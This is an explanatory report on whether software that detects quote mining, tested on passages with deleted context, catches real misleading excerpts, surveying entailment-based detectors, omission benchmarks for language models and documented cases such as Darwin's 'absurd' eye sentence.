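# Do Detectors Tested on Deleted Context Catch Real Quote Mining?

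## What is quote mining, and how could software detect it?

Quote mining, also called "contextomy" or "quoting out of context", is the use of a genuine excerpt to support a claim that its source, read as a whole, does not support. It gives readers a false belief about what the author thought. It occurs in election campaigns, film advertising and disputes over science, and exposing it is tedious because somebody has to find the source and read it.

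Software could in principle do part of that reading. A program can check how well an excerpt supports a claim on its own, then check again with the surrounding text restored. To find out whether such a detector works, its developers need misleading excerpts. An easy way to get them is a deletion test, in which a program removes words or sentences from a passage. But people who mine quotes mostly leave the text unchanged and choose where the excerpt starts and stops. A detector could therefore do well on the deletion test but badly on real mined quotes, and its developers couldn't tell from the test score.

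### What counts as quote mining

The phrase "quote mining" became popular in arguments with creationists. For the Talk.Origins Archive's *The Quote Mine Project* (2003), volunteers traced a creationist's list of 86 quotations to their sources. By what they called very generous standards, they found six that were in context and not otherwise bogus. They could not say who coined the term. The earliest uses they found were a February 1996 post in a newsgroup about comics and a March 1997 post in talk.origins, the newsgroup about evolution where the term then caught on.

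World Wide Words, a site about English vocabulary, says the historian Milton Mayer coined the older term "contextomy" in 1966 to describe how the Nazi editor Julius Streicher quoted Jewish scripture out of context in his newspaper. Matthew McGlone, who studies communication, introduced the term to media research in two 2005 articles, and computer scientists have since borrowed it from him.

Several other quotation faults look similar to quote mining but need different remedies. The Fallacy Files' *Familiar Misquotations* separates contextomies from bogus quotes, which somebody made up, and from misattributions, which are genuine words credited to the wrong person. In one of its bogus quotes, the lawyer Clarence Darrow calls it bigotry to teach only one theory of origins. He supposedly said this at the 1925 Scopes trial, but the trial transcript contains no such remark. Another fault is misquotation,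 which *Wrenching from Context* (Walton and Macagno, 2009) defines as a change to the wording, whereas the fallacy in the paper's title typically keeps the wording and changes the context.

Software can detect an invented, garbled or misattributed quote with a plain text search of the supposed source, because the quoted words are not there. The same search can't detect a mined quote, because its words do appear in the source.

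Researchers do not always separate quote mining from misquotation. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) calls a headline quote "contextomized" when its meaning differs from what the speaker said. Its leading example is a rewording, which is misquotation by Walton and Macagno's definition. A financial expert warned that the country might end up like Greece if it did not protect its fiscal health, but the headline said, in quotation marks, that a Greek-style debt crisis was on the horizon.

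Fair shortening is harder to distinguish from quote mining because all quotation is selective, as Walton and Macagno point out, so an omission alone does not make a quotation misleading. They give the example of President Johnson, who signed a health research bill in 1965 and quoted Jefferson as saying that the care of human life and happiness is the only legitimate object of good government. Jefferson had been talking about keeping the peace, and Johnson dropped the words "and not their destruction". Walton and Macagno hesitate to call this a fallacy. A detector should check whether the full source still supports the claim that the quotation is used to support. Motive is irrelevant to this test, because an honest reader who stops too early produces the same false support as a propagandist, and a program cannot tell them apart.

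### Darwin and the eye

The best-known example uses a sentence from Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Darwin wrote that to suppose natural selection had formed the eye "seems, I freely confess, absurd in the highest possible degree". According to the Talk.Origins Archive's *Claim CA113.1* (2001), Scott Huse's *The Collapse of Evolution* (1996) used the sentence as evidence that Darwin acknowledged that his own theory was inadequate.

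In the first edition of 1859, which Darwin Online reproduces, the next sentence begins "Yet reason tells me". In it, Darwin says the difficulty, "though insuperable by our imagination, can hardly be considered real" if three conditions hold: there are gradations from a complex eye down to a very simple one, each useful to its owner; eyes vary and the variations are inherited, which he says is certainly the case; and some variations help an animal as its conditions of life change. Three more pages on plausible intermediate eyes follow. Darwin liked to pose a damning question and then answer it, which makes him easy to misrepresent by quoting only the question.

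The edition matters more than one might expect. From 1861 on, as the variants at Darwin Online show, an extra sentence stands between the confession and the answer. It recalls that common sense once rejected the idea that the world turns round the sun, and concludes that the voice of the people is no guide in science. By 1872 Darwin had also rewritten the ending, so that the difficulty "should not be considered as subversive of the theory". (The Talk.Origins page cites the 1872 edition but prints the older wording, which is harmless for its purpose but would trip up a program that counts sentences.)

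In this report's terms, the 1859 *Origin* is the source, the "absurd" sentence is the excerpt, and the claim is that Darwin believed natural selection could not have produced the eye. The sentence beginning "Yet reason tells me" is the undermining passage, the part of the source that shows the excerpt does not support the claim.

### Scoring the claim twice

The basic detector relies on entailment. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. "All the shops were shut on Sunday" entails "the bakery was shut on Sunday", provided the bakery is a shop. Entailment is rarely this clear in ordinary prose, so a language model estimates how strongly the text supports the claim. This estimate is called an entailment score, and here it ranges from 0 to 1.

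Many systems sort the result into three classes. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which checks whether scientific papers cite other papers accurately, uses the labels support, contradict and null. The null label covers what this report calls insufficient evidence, text that neither supports nor refutes the claim. The difference between contradict and null matters because context can reverse an excerpt's meaning, as Darwin's next sentence does, or it can merely remove the support for a claim and leave the question open.

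The detector then works as follows.

1. Score the claim on the excerpt alone. Call the result S(0).
2. Go to the source and add the w sentences before the excerpt and the w sentences after it. This is context expansion.
3. Score the same claim on the longer text. Call the result S(w).
4. Subtract, and flag the excerpt if support has fallen by more than a chosen threshold t.

As a formula:

D(w) = S(0) − S(w); flag the excerpt if D(w) > t

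The example below applies the rule to Darwin, with t set at 0.30. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Text scored | Invented score | Drop D(w) | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpt alone | 0.90 | | |
| 1859 edition, w = 1 | 0.15 | 0.75 | yes |
| 1861 edition, w = 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | no |
| 1861 edition, w = 2 | 0.15 | 0.75 | yes |

With one sentence of context on each side, the detector catches the 1859 excerpt but misses the identical excerpt from 1861. The later edition adds a sentence about the sun between the excerpt and Darwin's reply. The new sentence hints that common sense is unreliable, which might slightly weaken support for the claim, but the reply is now one sentence outside the window. Setting w to 2 fixes this. This is an easy case because Darwin's reply is close to the excerpt in every edition. When an author's qualification is several pages away, no small value of w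 will include it.

The same excerpt can be fair evidence for a different claim. If someone quotes the "absurd" sentence to show that Darwin admitted the idea *seems* absurd, the quotation is fair, and the next sentence doesn't weaken it. A good model might therefore give 0.95 before expansion and 0.92 after, and the rule would not flag the quotation. Whether an excerpt misleads depends on the claim it is used to support, so a detector that isn't given the claim is missing part of the problem.

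One could make w very large, but the model could then miss the one relevant sentence among a lot of irrelevant text. The alternative is to retrieve passages from anywhere in the source. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of adding a cited paper's full text: selecting the sentences most similar to its abstract, selecting those most similar to the citing sentence, and feeding in the text directly. Selecting by similarity to the abstract worked best. They studied citing sentences, which usually paraphrase, so the result is only a hint about verbatim excerpts, but it suggests that which text is retrieved matters as well as how much.

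Developers usually choose w and t by trying values on known examples and keeping the ones that score best. If the missing words in every example are right beside the cut, a small w will look adequate.

### When nobody sees the whole source

A reader with the full source at hand can usually tell when a quote has been mined. But decomposed question answering splits a question into steps and gives each step to a separate judge, a person or a language model, who sees only a few short snippets of evidence instead of the full source. The method is attractive because small steps are easier to check and automate.

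Suppose the question is whether the founders of evolutionary theory had confidence in it. One judge must decide whether Darwin thought natural selection could account for the eye, but is given only the "absurd" sentence, so "no" is a sensible answer. Another judge then combines that answer with others, without seeing the *Origin*, and reaches the wrong conclusion even though no judge reasoned badly.

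Ought (2020), a research group that studied this kind of divided work, ran into the problem in an experiment with human judges. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false, and backed the claim with quotes either way. A different expert picked rebuttal quotes, which could show, among other things, that the supporting quotes were out of context. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The analysis covered 49 such arguments, 25 of them for false claims.

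One false claim had a film featuring a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and elsewhere mentioned that one of them was a college graduate. Ought described the pattern with two inequalities, in which S is the false claim, q the quote and t the full text of the review:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

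The judge finds the claim more likely than not from the quote alone, but very unlikely after seeing the review. The detector looks for the same drop, expressed here as a probability. The rebutters had trouble producing this drop. Sometimes a 200-character quote was too short, and 300 characters would have been enough. In other cases the relevant context was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no single short passage could counter the misleading one.

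Under one setting of the thresholds, nine false claims got past the judges. Ought attributed three of these partly to ambiguous or figurative evidence of this sort, and eight partly to judges not noticing that key evidence was missing (an argument could fail for more than one reason). The experiment was small and exploratory, and its results varied considerably with the thresholds. It also tested whether claims were judged correctly, not whether anyone could identify misleading excerpts. But it is closer to real quote mining than a deletion test is, because people chose the quotes from unedited text, sometimes to make a false claim look true. Hearing the other side doesn't reliably help either. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), debate did not help the human judges, who also had only limited access to the passage.

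### Measuring a detector

Recall is the share of misleading excerpts that a detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of fair excerpts that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged excerpts that really are misleading. (Ought used the word "recall" for the share of *true claims* that its judges accepted, so its figures do not compare with a detector's.)

Precision depends heavily on how common quote mining is in a test set, so it is a poor basis for comparing test sets with different proportions of misleading excerpts. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 excerpts, of which 100 are misleading. It flags 80 of those and 45 of the 900 fair ones, so its recall is 80%, its false alarm rate 5% and its precision 64%. If only 10 of the 1,000 excerpts were misleading, the same detector would catch 8 and raise about 50 false alarms. Its precision would drop to roughly 14%, even though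 its recall and false alarm rate had not changed.

The transfer gap avoids this by holding the false alarm rate fixed:

transfer gap = recall on a deletion test − recall on human-selected excerpts, at the same false alarm rate

A human-selected excerpt here means a misleading one that a person chose from an unedited source. Suppose a detector flags 85% of program-made deletions and 55% of human-selected excerpts, with 5% false alarms on each set (these figures are again invented). The transfer gap is then 30 percentage points. The comparison must account for false alarms because lowering the threshold t raises recall on both sets, and a detector that flags every excerpt has perfect recall and no gap but is useless. Direct measurements of the transfer gap are scarce, and there may be none.

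## How are tests made by deleting context?

Many deletion tests exist, but most come from research on automated fact-checking and question answering. Their makers wanted models to recognise when evidence is insufficient instead of guessing, and were not particularly interested in quote mining.

A quote miner leaves out text that would weaken the claim. In a typical fact-checking test, a program instead takes a passage that supports the claim and deletes the supporting part, so the correct label for the remaining text is "insufficient evidence". A quote-mining detector also has to tell support from insufficient evidence every time it scores a passage. But these tests never require a model to find a passage that undermines the claim, and a model can be bad at that even if it is good at telling support from insufficient evidence.

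### Building SufficientFacts

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, for example, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) built the SufficientFacts test set from three datasets that pair claims with "gold" evidence, meaning text already known to settle the claim. In FEVER, people wrote claims from Wikipedia pages, and for 87% of the claims the evidence is a single sentence. HoVer's claims need two to four sentences from different Wikipedia articles. VitaminC is based on Wikipedia edits that changed a fact, with claims written to fit the old or the new wording. Because the models are given gold evidence, their wrong answers can't be the result of a bad search.

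The construction has five steps.

1. Train three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) to judge claims against evidence, and keep only the test items that all three get right.
2. Use a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, to delete either a whole sentence or one optional phrase from the evidence.
3. Run the three models on the shortened evidence and sort the items into three groups: all three models classify the evidence as sufficient, all three classify it as insufficient, or they disagree.
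4. Draw the same number of items from each group.
5. Have three annotators decide whether the remaining evidence still settles the claim, and use the majority's answer as the label.

A phrase is optional if the sentence is still grammatical without it. The program deletes seven kinds: prepositional phrases, subordinate clauses, and modifiers that are nouns, adjectives, adverbs, numbers or dates. Evidence in VitaminC is always one sentence long, so the program deletes only phrases there. Atanasova and colleagues tried to avoid deletions that would flip a sentence's meaning and so turn support for a claim into refutation, or the reverse.

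Here is one of their FEVER items, in which the program deletes a noun modifier.

| Part of the item | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Vedam is a drama film. |
| Evidence before deletion | Vedam is a 2010 Indian drama film … |
| Evidence after deletion | Vedam is a 2010 Indian film … |

The shortened sentence reads well and doesn't contradict the claim, but someone who reads only this sentence can't tell what sort of film Vedam is.

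The annotators were crowd workers who had passed a nine-item qualification test. They were instructed to ignore anything they already knew about the subject, which had been one of the hardest parts of the test for them. Their agreement was still high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81. This statistic measures agreement among several raters, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. FEVER's and HoVer's annotators had reached 0.68 and 0.63 on the related task of checking the claims.

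The human check was necessary because deleting words automatically doesn't guarantee that the remaining evidence is insufficient. Of the 3,000 items, 775 still had enough evidence after the deletion, nearly always because the deleted words were irrelevant to the claim and occasionally because the remaining text repeated them.

### What the 2022 models missed

BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT are tiny by current standards, so their scores are outdated. The differences between kinds of deletion are more interesting. The models did worst when the program had deleted an adverb that the claim depended on, detecting the gap only 21% of the time, compared with 63% when it had deleted a date.

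In one adverb item, the claim is that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay for *Natural Born Killers*, and the evidence describes the screenplay as "heavily revised" by him and others. Without "heavily", the evidence still shows that he revised it, but not how much. After adverbs, subordinate clauses were the hardest deletions for the models to detect. This is a little worrying for quote mining, because authors often put their qualifications in adverbs and subordinate clauses ("partly", "although the sample was small"). It is only a hint, since the models had to notice missing support and never had to find a qualification.

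The models also missed deleted sentences more often than deleted phrases. The table covers the items where all three models still classified the evidence as sufficient, and gives the number that annotators labelled insufficient.

| Dataset and type of deletion | Insufficient according to annotators, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| FEVER, sentences | 119 |
| HoVer, sentences | 156 |
| FEVER, phrases | 51 |
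| HoVer, phrases | 55 |
| VitaminC, phrases | 49 |

Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to combine facts from several sentences, which HoVer's claims always require. When all three models classified the evidence as *insufficient*, annotators agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases.

Atanasova and colleagues drew 200 items from each group however common that group was, so 119 out of 200 can't be read as a 60% error rate on FEVER sentences. Of the 2,225 items that annotators labelled insufficient, all three models missed 430, or 19%, but that share also depends on the sampling. If, hypothetically, 80% of all deletions before sampling had fallen into the group where all three models classified the evidence as sufficient, and 10% into each of the other groups, the same annotator verdicts would imply that all three models missed 66% of the insufficient items. The figures for adverbs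 and dates come from the same sample, so they aren't natural detection rates either.

The individual models also showed a trade-off between recall and false alarms. ALBERT detected the most insufficient evidence but wrongly rejected the most sufficient evidence, and BERT did the opposite.

### Training on deletions

Atanasova and colleagues then used deletion to make training data. For each claim whose evidence settled it, they kept the original example and added three variants. Two of the variants use a distractor, which is the non-evidence sentence from the same document that shares the most words with the claim.

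| Text given to the model | Label |
|---|---|
| Original evidence plus the distractor | Same as the original |
| Original evidence with a deletion | Not enough information |
| Distractor alone | Not enough information |

A deletion entered the training data for one model only if the other two models classified the remaining evidence as insufficient. No human checked these labels, but the method was reasonable given how reliable unanimous judgments of insufficiency had been.

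They tried two ways of using the variants. The first was to add them to the training set. The second was contrastive training, which adds a penalty that pushes the model to represent the original evidence similarly to the padded version and differently from the insufficient ones. The table gives macro F1 scores on SufficientFacts for an ensemble that takes the majority verdict of the three models. Macro F1 combines precision and recall into one number for each class and averages over the classes.

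| Dataset | Ordinary training | Contrastive training | Variants added to training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 61.36 | 69.90 | 69.25 |
| HoVer | 65.88 | 78.05 | 79.07 |
| VitaminC | 66.76 | 70.42 | 78.60 |

These gains are large, and they came partly from the models learning to use the evidence. After ordinary training on HoVer, BERT gave a verdict on 36% of items even when it received the claim without evidence. After training on the variants, every model did so on less than 1% of items.

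But the training and test deletions come from the same procedure and the same three datasets. A model could raise its score by learning what this parser's deletions tend to look like, without getting better at judging evidence. The gain therefore doesn't show that the skill transfers to anything else. On HoVer's ordinary test items, adding the variants raised the ensemble's score only from 82.73 to 83.65.

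Atanasova and colleagues ran one test without deletions, pairing each claim with the evidence for a different claim that shared many words with it. On FEVER, adding the variants raised the ensemble's accuracy from 84.24% to 90.95%. On VitaminC, the ensemble gained about two points, while ALBERT fell from 80.69% to 75.69%. Even this test is fairly close to the training data, which already contained distractors labelled as insufficient.

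A later experiment shows that a model can score perfectly on one kind of constructed example and fail completely on another. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained a model on examples in which a fixed placeholder stood in for missing evidence. Its F1 for insufficient evidence was perfect on new placeholder examples and zero on passages that were related to the claim but incomplete. They chose a placeholder because it is crude, much cruder than a parser's deletion, so this is an extreme case.

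### Cheap labels, up to a point

Developers still have good reason to use deletion tests, because the labels are cheap. Atanasova and colleagues paid ten cents a judgement, so three judgements on each of 3,000 items would cost about $900. Finding 3,000 mined quotes and reading all of their sources would cost far more.

Deletion also lets the developer control how the original passage and the edited one differ. They are identical except for the deleted words, so if a model's answer changes, the deletion caused the change. The developer can delete only adverbs or only dates, or vary how much text is deleted, and compare the results. Real quotations differ in topic, length, author and much else at once, so it is hard to tell why a detector failed on one and not on another.

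The third advantage of deleting context is that the correct labels are known, though they are most reliable for short passages. A long document may state a fact more than once, so deleting one statement can leave another in place. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* when they tried to remove facts from clinical notes. About a third of the facts they mapped (574 of 1,791) appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check by a panel of models. The rest failed mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or because the note no longer read naturally.

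The items that pass checking tend to be those where a single deletion fully removes the fact, so a developer who discards the failures ends up with a test set that is easier and tidier than real documents. To address this, Fox and colleagues also built notes that deliberately kept a trace of the removed fact.

### Omission tests since 2025

Newer tests use larger models and more varied material, and several suggest that models are worse at detecting missing text than wrong text.

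In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy from which a program had deleted about a tenth of the lines, then asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, averaged an F1 of only 71.2%, with 87.3% on poems and 30.9% on code changes. When Fu and colleagues instead inserted foreign lines into the poems, all three models they tried found nearly all of the inserted lines.

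They suggest this happens because attention, the mechanism these models use to relate one piece of text to another, has nothing to attach to where text is missing. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation, but a quote miner is unlikely to mark the gaps. Scores fell when fewer lines were missing, which is also discouraging because a mined quote may depend on leaving out just one sentence.

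These results date from mid-2025, and newer models have since been released. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which reran the benchmark for a project on reproducible evaluation, keeps the published Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures only as a historical reference because the model has been withdrawn. AbsenceBench also involves no claim, so it scores every missing line equally, whether or not the omission would change what a reader believes.

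The clinical notes are closer to quote mining. A model acting as a judge sees the full source, a transcript of a consultation, and must decide whether a much shorter note leaves out something that matters. Fox and colleagues had the judge score complete notes and copies they had tampered with. Across eight versions of the judge, the tampered copy scored lower 79% to 94% of the time when they had added or altered a fact. When they had deleted a fact, it scored lower 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A second family of models showed the same weakness.

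In practice a judge has no complete note to compare with, so recall and false alarms on single notes are more useful figures. Fox and colleagues got much better results when they had the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appears in the note, instead of prompting it to look for anything missing.

| Method | Recall on notes with a deleted fact | False alarm rate |
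|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges that scored the whole note | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps for listing and checking facts | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that does both | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method misses nearly two-thirds of the omissions. The whole-note judges ran with reasoning switched off, as cheap commercial checks often do, so the same model could do better than the first row shows if reasoning were on. Fox works at Composo, which runs this kind of judge, so an independent replication would be useful. The thresholds set on this benchmark also didn't transfer to real notes from commercial products.

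*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that review lists of acceptable answers. When two items were missing from a list, the models recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time, yet they readily proposed additions to complete lists. A more capable model, GPT-5.1, proposed more additions but was no better at finding the missing items.

### Scores for current models

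Few results are available yet for models released in the second half of 2026. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on six datasets, one of which, NeoQA, uses deletion. Its questions are about invented news events, so a model can't supply missing information from memory. For each question, the test compares a set of passages that contains the answer with a set that lacks a needed passage. Deletion makes the second set smaller, so a model could tell the two apart by size without reading them. Chen and colleagues chose NeoQA partly because its sets range from one passage to 120, which makes size little help in detecting a deletion.

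GPT-6 Luna scored 0.676 at ranking the sufficient set above the insufficient one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was its lowest score on the six datasets, compared with 0.864 on one where the passages stay the same and the question changes. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, because the model gave only yes-or-no answers, which often tied, and each tie counted as half. A much smaller system that Chen and colleagues designed for the task scored 0.773 on the same deletions.

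Twelve smaller models also received questions with insufficient evidence, along with instructions to reply "unanswerable" where appropriate. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of these questions. So a detector can't rely on a model to report that its evidence is incomplete, even when prompted to.

A system trained for this type of test can do very well on it. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) built 4,026 items from questions that need facts from several passages, and removed a necessary fact from some of the items. Their system reached a macro F1 of 0.9075, against 0.7284 for GPT-4o, a general model that was already old by then. GPT-4o did better than their system on a different benchmark, of answers that stray from their sources. Like the SufficientFacts models, the *SURE-RAG* system had been trained on items built the same way as its test items.

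Memorization can also distort the results. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) deleted worked examples from 53 linguistic puzzles and used a language model to judge whether each puzzle was still solvable. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On some puzzles the judge had confirmed as unsolvable, a model scored as well as it had before the deletion, or better, presumably because it had memorized the answers in training. A test built from famous texts would carry the same risk. A model that has memorized much of the *Origin of Species* might flag the "absurd" sentence without using the restored context, and then fail on quotes from an obscure author.

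### When a language model does the deleting

A parser can remove only whole grammatical units, and it does so without regard to the claim's meaning. A language model can rewrite the passage so that the gap doesn't show. For *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted the model Qwen3-32B to go through a passage sentence by sentence and remove the evidence for a given answer, while keeping the text coherent and mostly unchanged. Two postgraduate students then checked the results, keeping 762 of 1,000 rewrites for ordinary questions and 791 of 1,000 for questions whose passages contradict well-known facts. Between a fifth and a quarter of the rewrites failed, so a language model's rewrites need human checking too.

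Other tests vary how much evidence is missing. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) uses four versions of each context. One is nearly unrelated to the question, one lacks a single fact needed to connect the others, one has just enough evidence, and one has more than enough. A program discards all four if either insufficient version reveals the answer. Such a set can show at which level of evidence a model's judgement changes, which a single deletion cannot.

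Rewriting makes test items smoother but less like quotations, which must use the author's own words. The rewritten passages also still contain too little evidence, whereas a mined quote seems to contain enough. Models may handle these two defects differently. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a study by Setiawan of small language models in which an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

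## How do people choose misleading excerpts?

The words that would correct a mined quote may be in the same sentence as the excerpt, in the next paragraph or a hundred pages away. A detector that uses context expansion has to reach those words, so it helps to sort real cases by where the missing context lies.

Two public collections print mined quotes beside the original text. The Fallacy Files' *Familiar Contextomies* covers politicians, judges, reporters and eyewitnesses. Volunteers began the Talk.Origins Archive's *Original Quote Mine Project* with one creationist's list of 86 quotations and later added four sets, bringing the index to 138.

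### Cuts inside one sentence

The smallest cut removes a qualifying clause. The creationist's list quotes the biologist Joel Cracraft as writing that it "should come as no surprise" that fossil species both intermediate in form and in the right layer of rock are hard to find. The Talk.Origins Archive gives the whole sentence, which begins with the condition that a fossil's position in the rock is an important criterion for recognising it as an ancestor. In a passage complaining about creationists who misquote palaeontologists, Cracraft was explaining what follows from a method that other palaeontologists disputed. The miner dropped the "if" clause and capitalised "it", so the remainder looks like a complete sentence.

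An added capital letter also hides the cut in a quotation from Christopher McGowan, which appears in the list as "We have so many gaps in the evolutionary history of life". McGowan had just explained that soft-bodied animals leave few fossils, so he wrote that it was "hardly surprising, then, that we have so many gaps".

Some misleading excerpts leave out words from the middle of a sentence. In a 1948 policy paper about Asia, the American diplomat George Kennan wrote that his government should stop talking about "vague and—for the Far East—unreal objectives such as human rights". The version in circulation replaces "for the Far East" with an ellipsis, so Kennan seems to dismiss human rights everywhere. The Fallacy Files calls this the most misleading of the excerpt's several ellipses.

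A quoter can also mislead by introducing an accurate quotation wrongly. In 1785 James Madison, arguing against a tax to pay for religious teaching, listed the bad "fruits" that "the legal establishment of Christianity" had borne over almost fifteen centuries. A 2005 article in *The Nation* quoted the fruits accurately (pride, ignorance, superstition and so on) but introduced them as the fruits of Christianity itself. Other writers have used the same document in favor of religion, by trimming one of its sentences to "Religion is the foundation of government". In the full sentence, "the basis and foundation of Government" is part of Madison's name for Virginia's declaration of rights.

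### Context in the neighbouring sentences

Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* includes a clip of Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, saying that there is a tie between Iraq and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The clip omits her next sentence, in which she said she did not mean that Saddam Hussein or his regime had been involved. Adding that sentence would be enough to show that the excerpt is misleading. She then described a looser link through "ideologies of hatred".

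Recognizing other misleading excerpts requires more of the surrounding text. During the titles of Oliver Stone's *JFK*, President Kennedy tells the broadcaster Walter Cronkite that the Vietnamese are the ones who have to win or lose the war. The clip fits the film's theory that Kennedy intended to withdraw American advisers. Several sentences later in the interview, Kennedy said that he disagreed with those who wanted to withdraw, and that withdrawing "would be a great mistake".

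The correcting text can also come before the excerpt. The creationist's list quotes the palaeontologist Steven Stanley as writing that the fossil record "does not convincingly document a single transition from one species to another". Jon Barber, the volunteer who traced the passage, concluded that Stanley meant only the record in the Bighorn Basin in Wyoming. In the sentence just before the excerpt, Stanley writes only that careful collecting has "shown otherwise", and the sentence just after it is about how long species lasted. A detector that adds one sentence on each side (w = 1) would therefore get no mention of the basin, while one that adds two (w = 2) would get two mentions.

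### Passages joined across pages

An ellipsis can replace any amount of text. One widely copied quotation from Barbara Stahl's *Vertebrate History* (1974) joins three fragments from two pages. In them, Stahl writes that the origin of feathers "defies analysis", that no transitional fossil is known, and that the fossil record does not bear out a long evolution from scales. The Talk.Origins Archive restores the omitted text, including Stahl's reasons for thinking feathers did come from scales. Both consist of keratin, the protein in hair and nails, and both grow from small bumps on the skin.

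Some quote miners don't mark what they leave out. The creationist's list has T. Neville George calling the fossil record "almost unmanageably rich" and then, apparently right afterwards, "composed mainly of gaps". The Talk.Origins Archive shows that the two statements are two pages apart. Between them, George wrote that palaeontology now offered "the strongest support" for evolution. Barber became suspicious because the citation gave pages 1 to 3 for such a short quotation.

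In an excerpt from Niles Eldredge and Ian Tattersall, the first sentence comes from page 59 and is about mass extinctions. The second is half of a sentence about gradual change from page 163, and nothing marks the gap between them. Barber found two websites that list these as separate quotations, one after the other, with the correct page numbers, so someone may have merged them by accident while copying.

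Joined excerpts complicate context expansion because their pieces come from different places in the source. The detector must locate each piece and then add the text around it.

### Other people's opinions

John Adams wrote "the best of all possible worlds, if there were no religion in it", and opponents of religion quote this as his opinion. In his letter, he put the words in quotation marks as something he had often been about to exclaim. He then wrote that the exclamation would have been fanatical, and that a world without religion would be hell.

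Authors do not always mark reported views this clearly. Three entries on the creationist's list come from a passage in which Eldredge summarised the ideas of an earlier palaeontologist, George Gaylord Simpson. One of the quoted sentences says that most large groups of organisms appear "rather suddenly" in the fossil record, and nothing in it attributes this view to anyone else. The sentence before it has only "he went on", and Simpson's name is one sentence further back. The context at w = 1 would therefore show only that the view may belong to an unnamed man, and w = 2 would be needed to identify him as Simpson.

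### Metaphor, irony and tone

The reporter Mike Walter saw an airliner hit the Pentagon on 11 September 2001 and told CNN that it "was like a cruise missile with wings". Conspiracy theorists quote this as evidence that a missile hit the building. Three sentences earlier, Walter had said that he saw "an American Airlines jet".

Irony causes similar trouble, because a literal reading often seems most sensible until the reader knows the author's tone. Ought had this problem with the film reviews it used, where the literal meaning of some figurative or ironic quotes was more plausible without the context.

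Transcribing speech can remove the speaker's tone of voice. On the same day as Walter's interview, CNN's Jamie McIntyre said there was no evidence of a plane having crashed "anywhere near the Pentagon". He was answering a question about whether the plane had come down short of the building, and in the recording he stresses the word "near". A transcript usually doesn't show that stress, even though it includes the question.

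### Accurate excerpts from unrepresentative passages

Advertisements for the film *Se7en* (1995) quoted the critic Owen Gleiberman's phrase "a small masterpiece". He was describing the opening credits, and he gave the film as a whole a B minus.

The creationist's list quotes Douglas Futuyma's admission in *Science on Trial* (1983), a defence of evolution, that the fossil record has "provided disappointingly few gradual series". The paragraph before the excerpt describes fossils that link fish to amphibians, and reptiles to both birds and mammals. In the sentence after the excerpt, Futuyma wrote that "we are fortunate to have as many transitions as we do". Although the excerpt is accurate about one difficulty, it misleads readers about his assessment of the evidence.

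Some excerpts of this form are close to fair quotation. In 1952 Frank Carpenter wrote that there was no fossil evidence about the origin of insects, and Barber concedes that creationists who quote this are, strictly speaking, not taking it out of context. Carpenter's next sentence cites other evidence, from anatomy and embryos, that insects probably came from a land-dwelling arthropod. The excerpt is therefore good evidence about the fossils known in 1952, but it does little to show that Carpenter doubted evolution.

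### Context that is not in the source

Context expansion can't help when the correcting fact is outside the text. Rice gave her interview in November 2003, eight months after the invasion of Iraq. Moore's film doesn't give the date, so viewers may think she was making the case for war. An antisemitic leaflet from 1964 presented a speech about the crucifixion as the writer Ben Hecht's own opinion, although the speaker is a character in one of his novels. A detector would need information that the source is fiction.

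Sometimes nobody can check the source. The creationist Luther Sunderland interviewed Eldredge and printed selected remarks without a transcript. Eldredge complained that Sunderland had distorted his views, but a Talk.Origins volunteer admits this is hard to prove without the full interview.

### How common is each form?

Neither collection answers this question, because the Fallacy Files arranges its cases by speaker and Talk.Origins arranges them largely by subject. The Talk.Origins volunteers accepted six of 86 quotations as fair, but the collection does not divide the other 80 by form.

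The Talk.Origins material is also narrow. Its index attributes 21 of the original 86 quotations to Stephen Jay Gould or Eldredge, alone or with co-authors, and another seven to Darwin. Gould and Eldredge argued that species mostly stay the same and then change quickly, so their books contain many remarks about gaps in the fossil record that sound like doubts about evolution. A detector could do well on these excerpts by learning to flag such remarks, which would help little with excerpts about politics or medicine.

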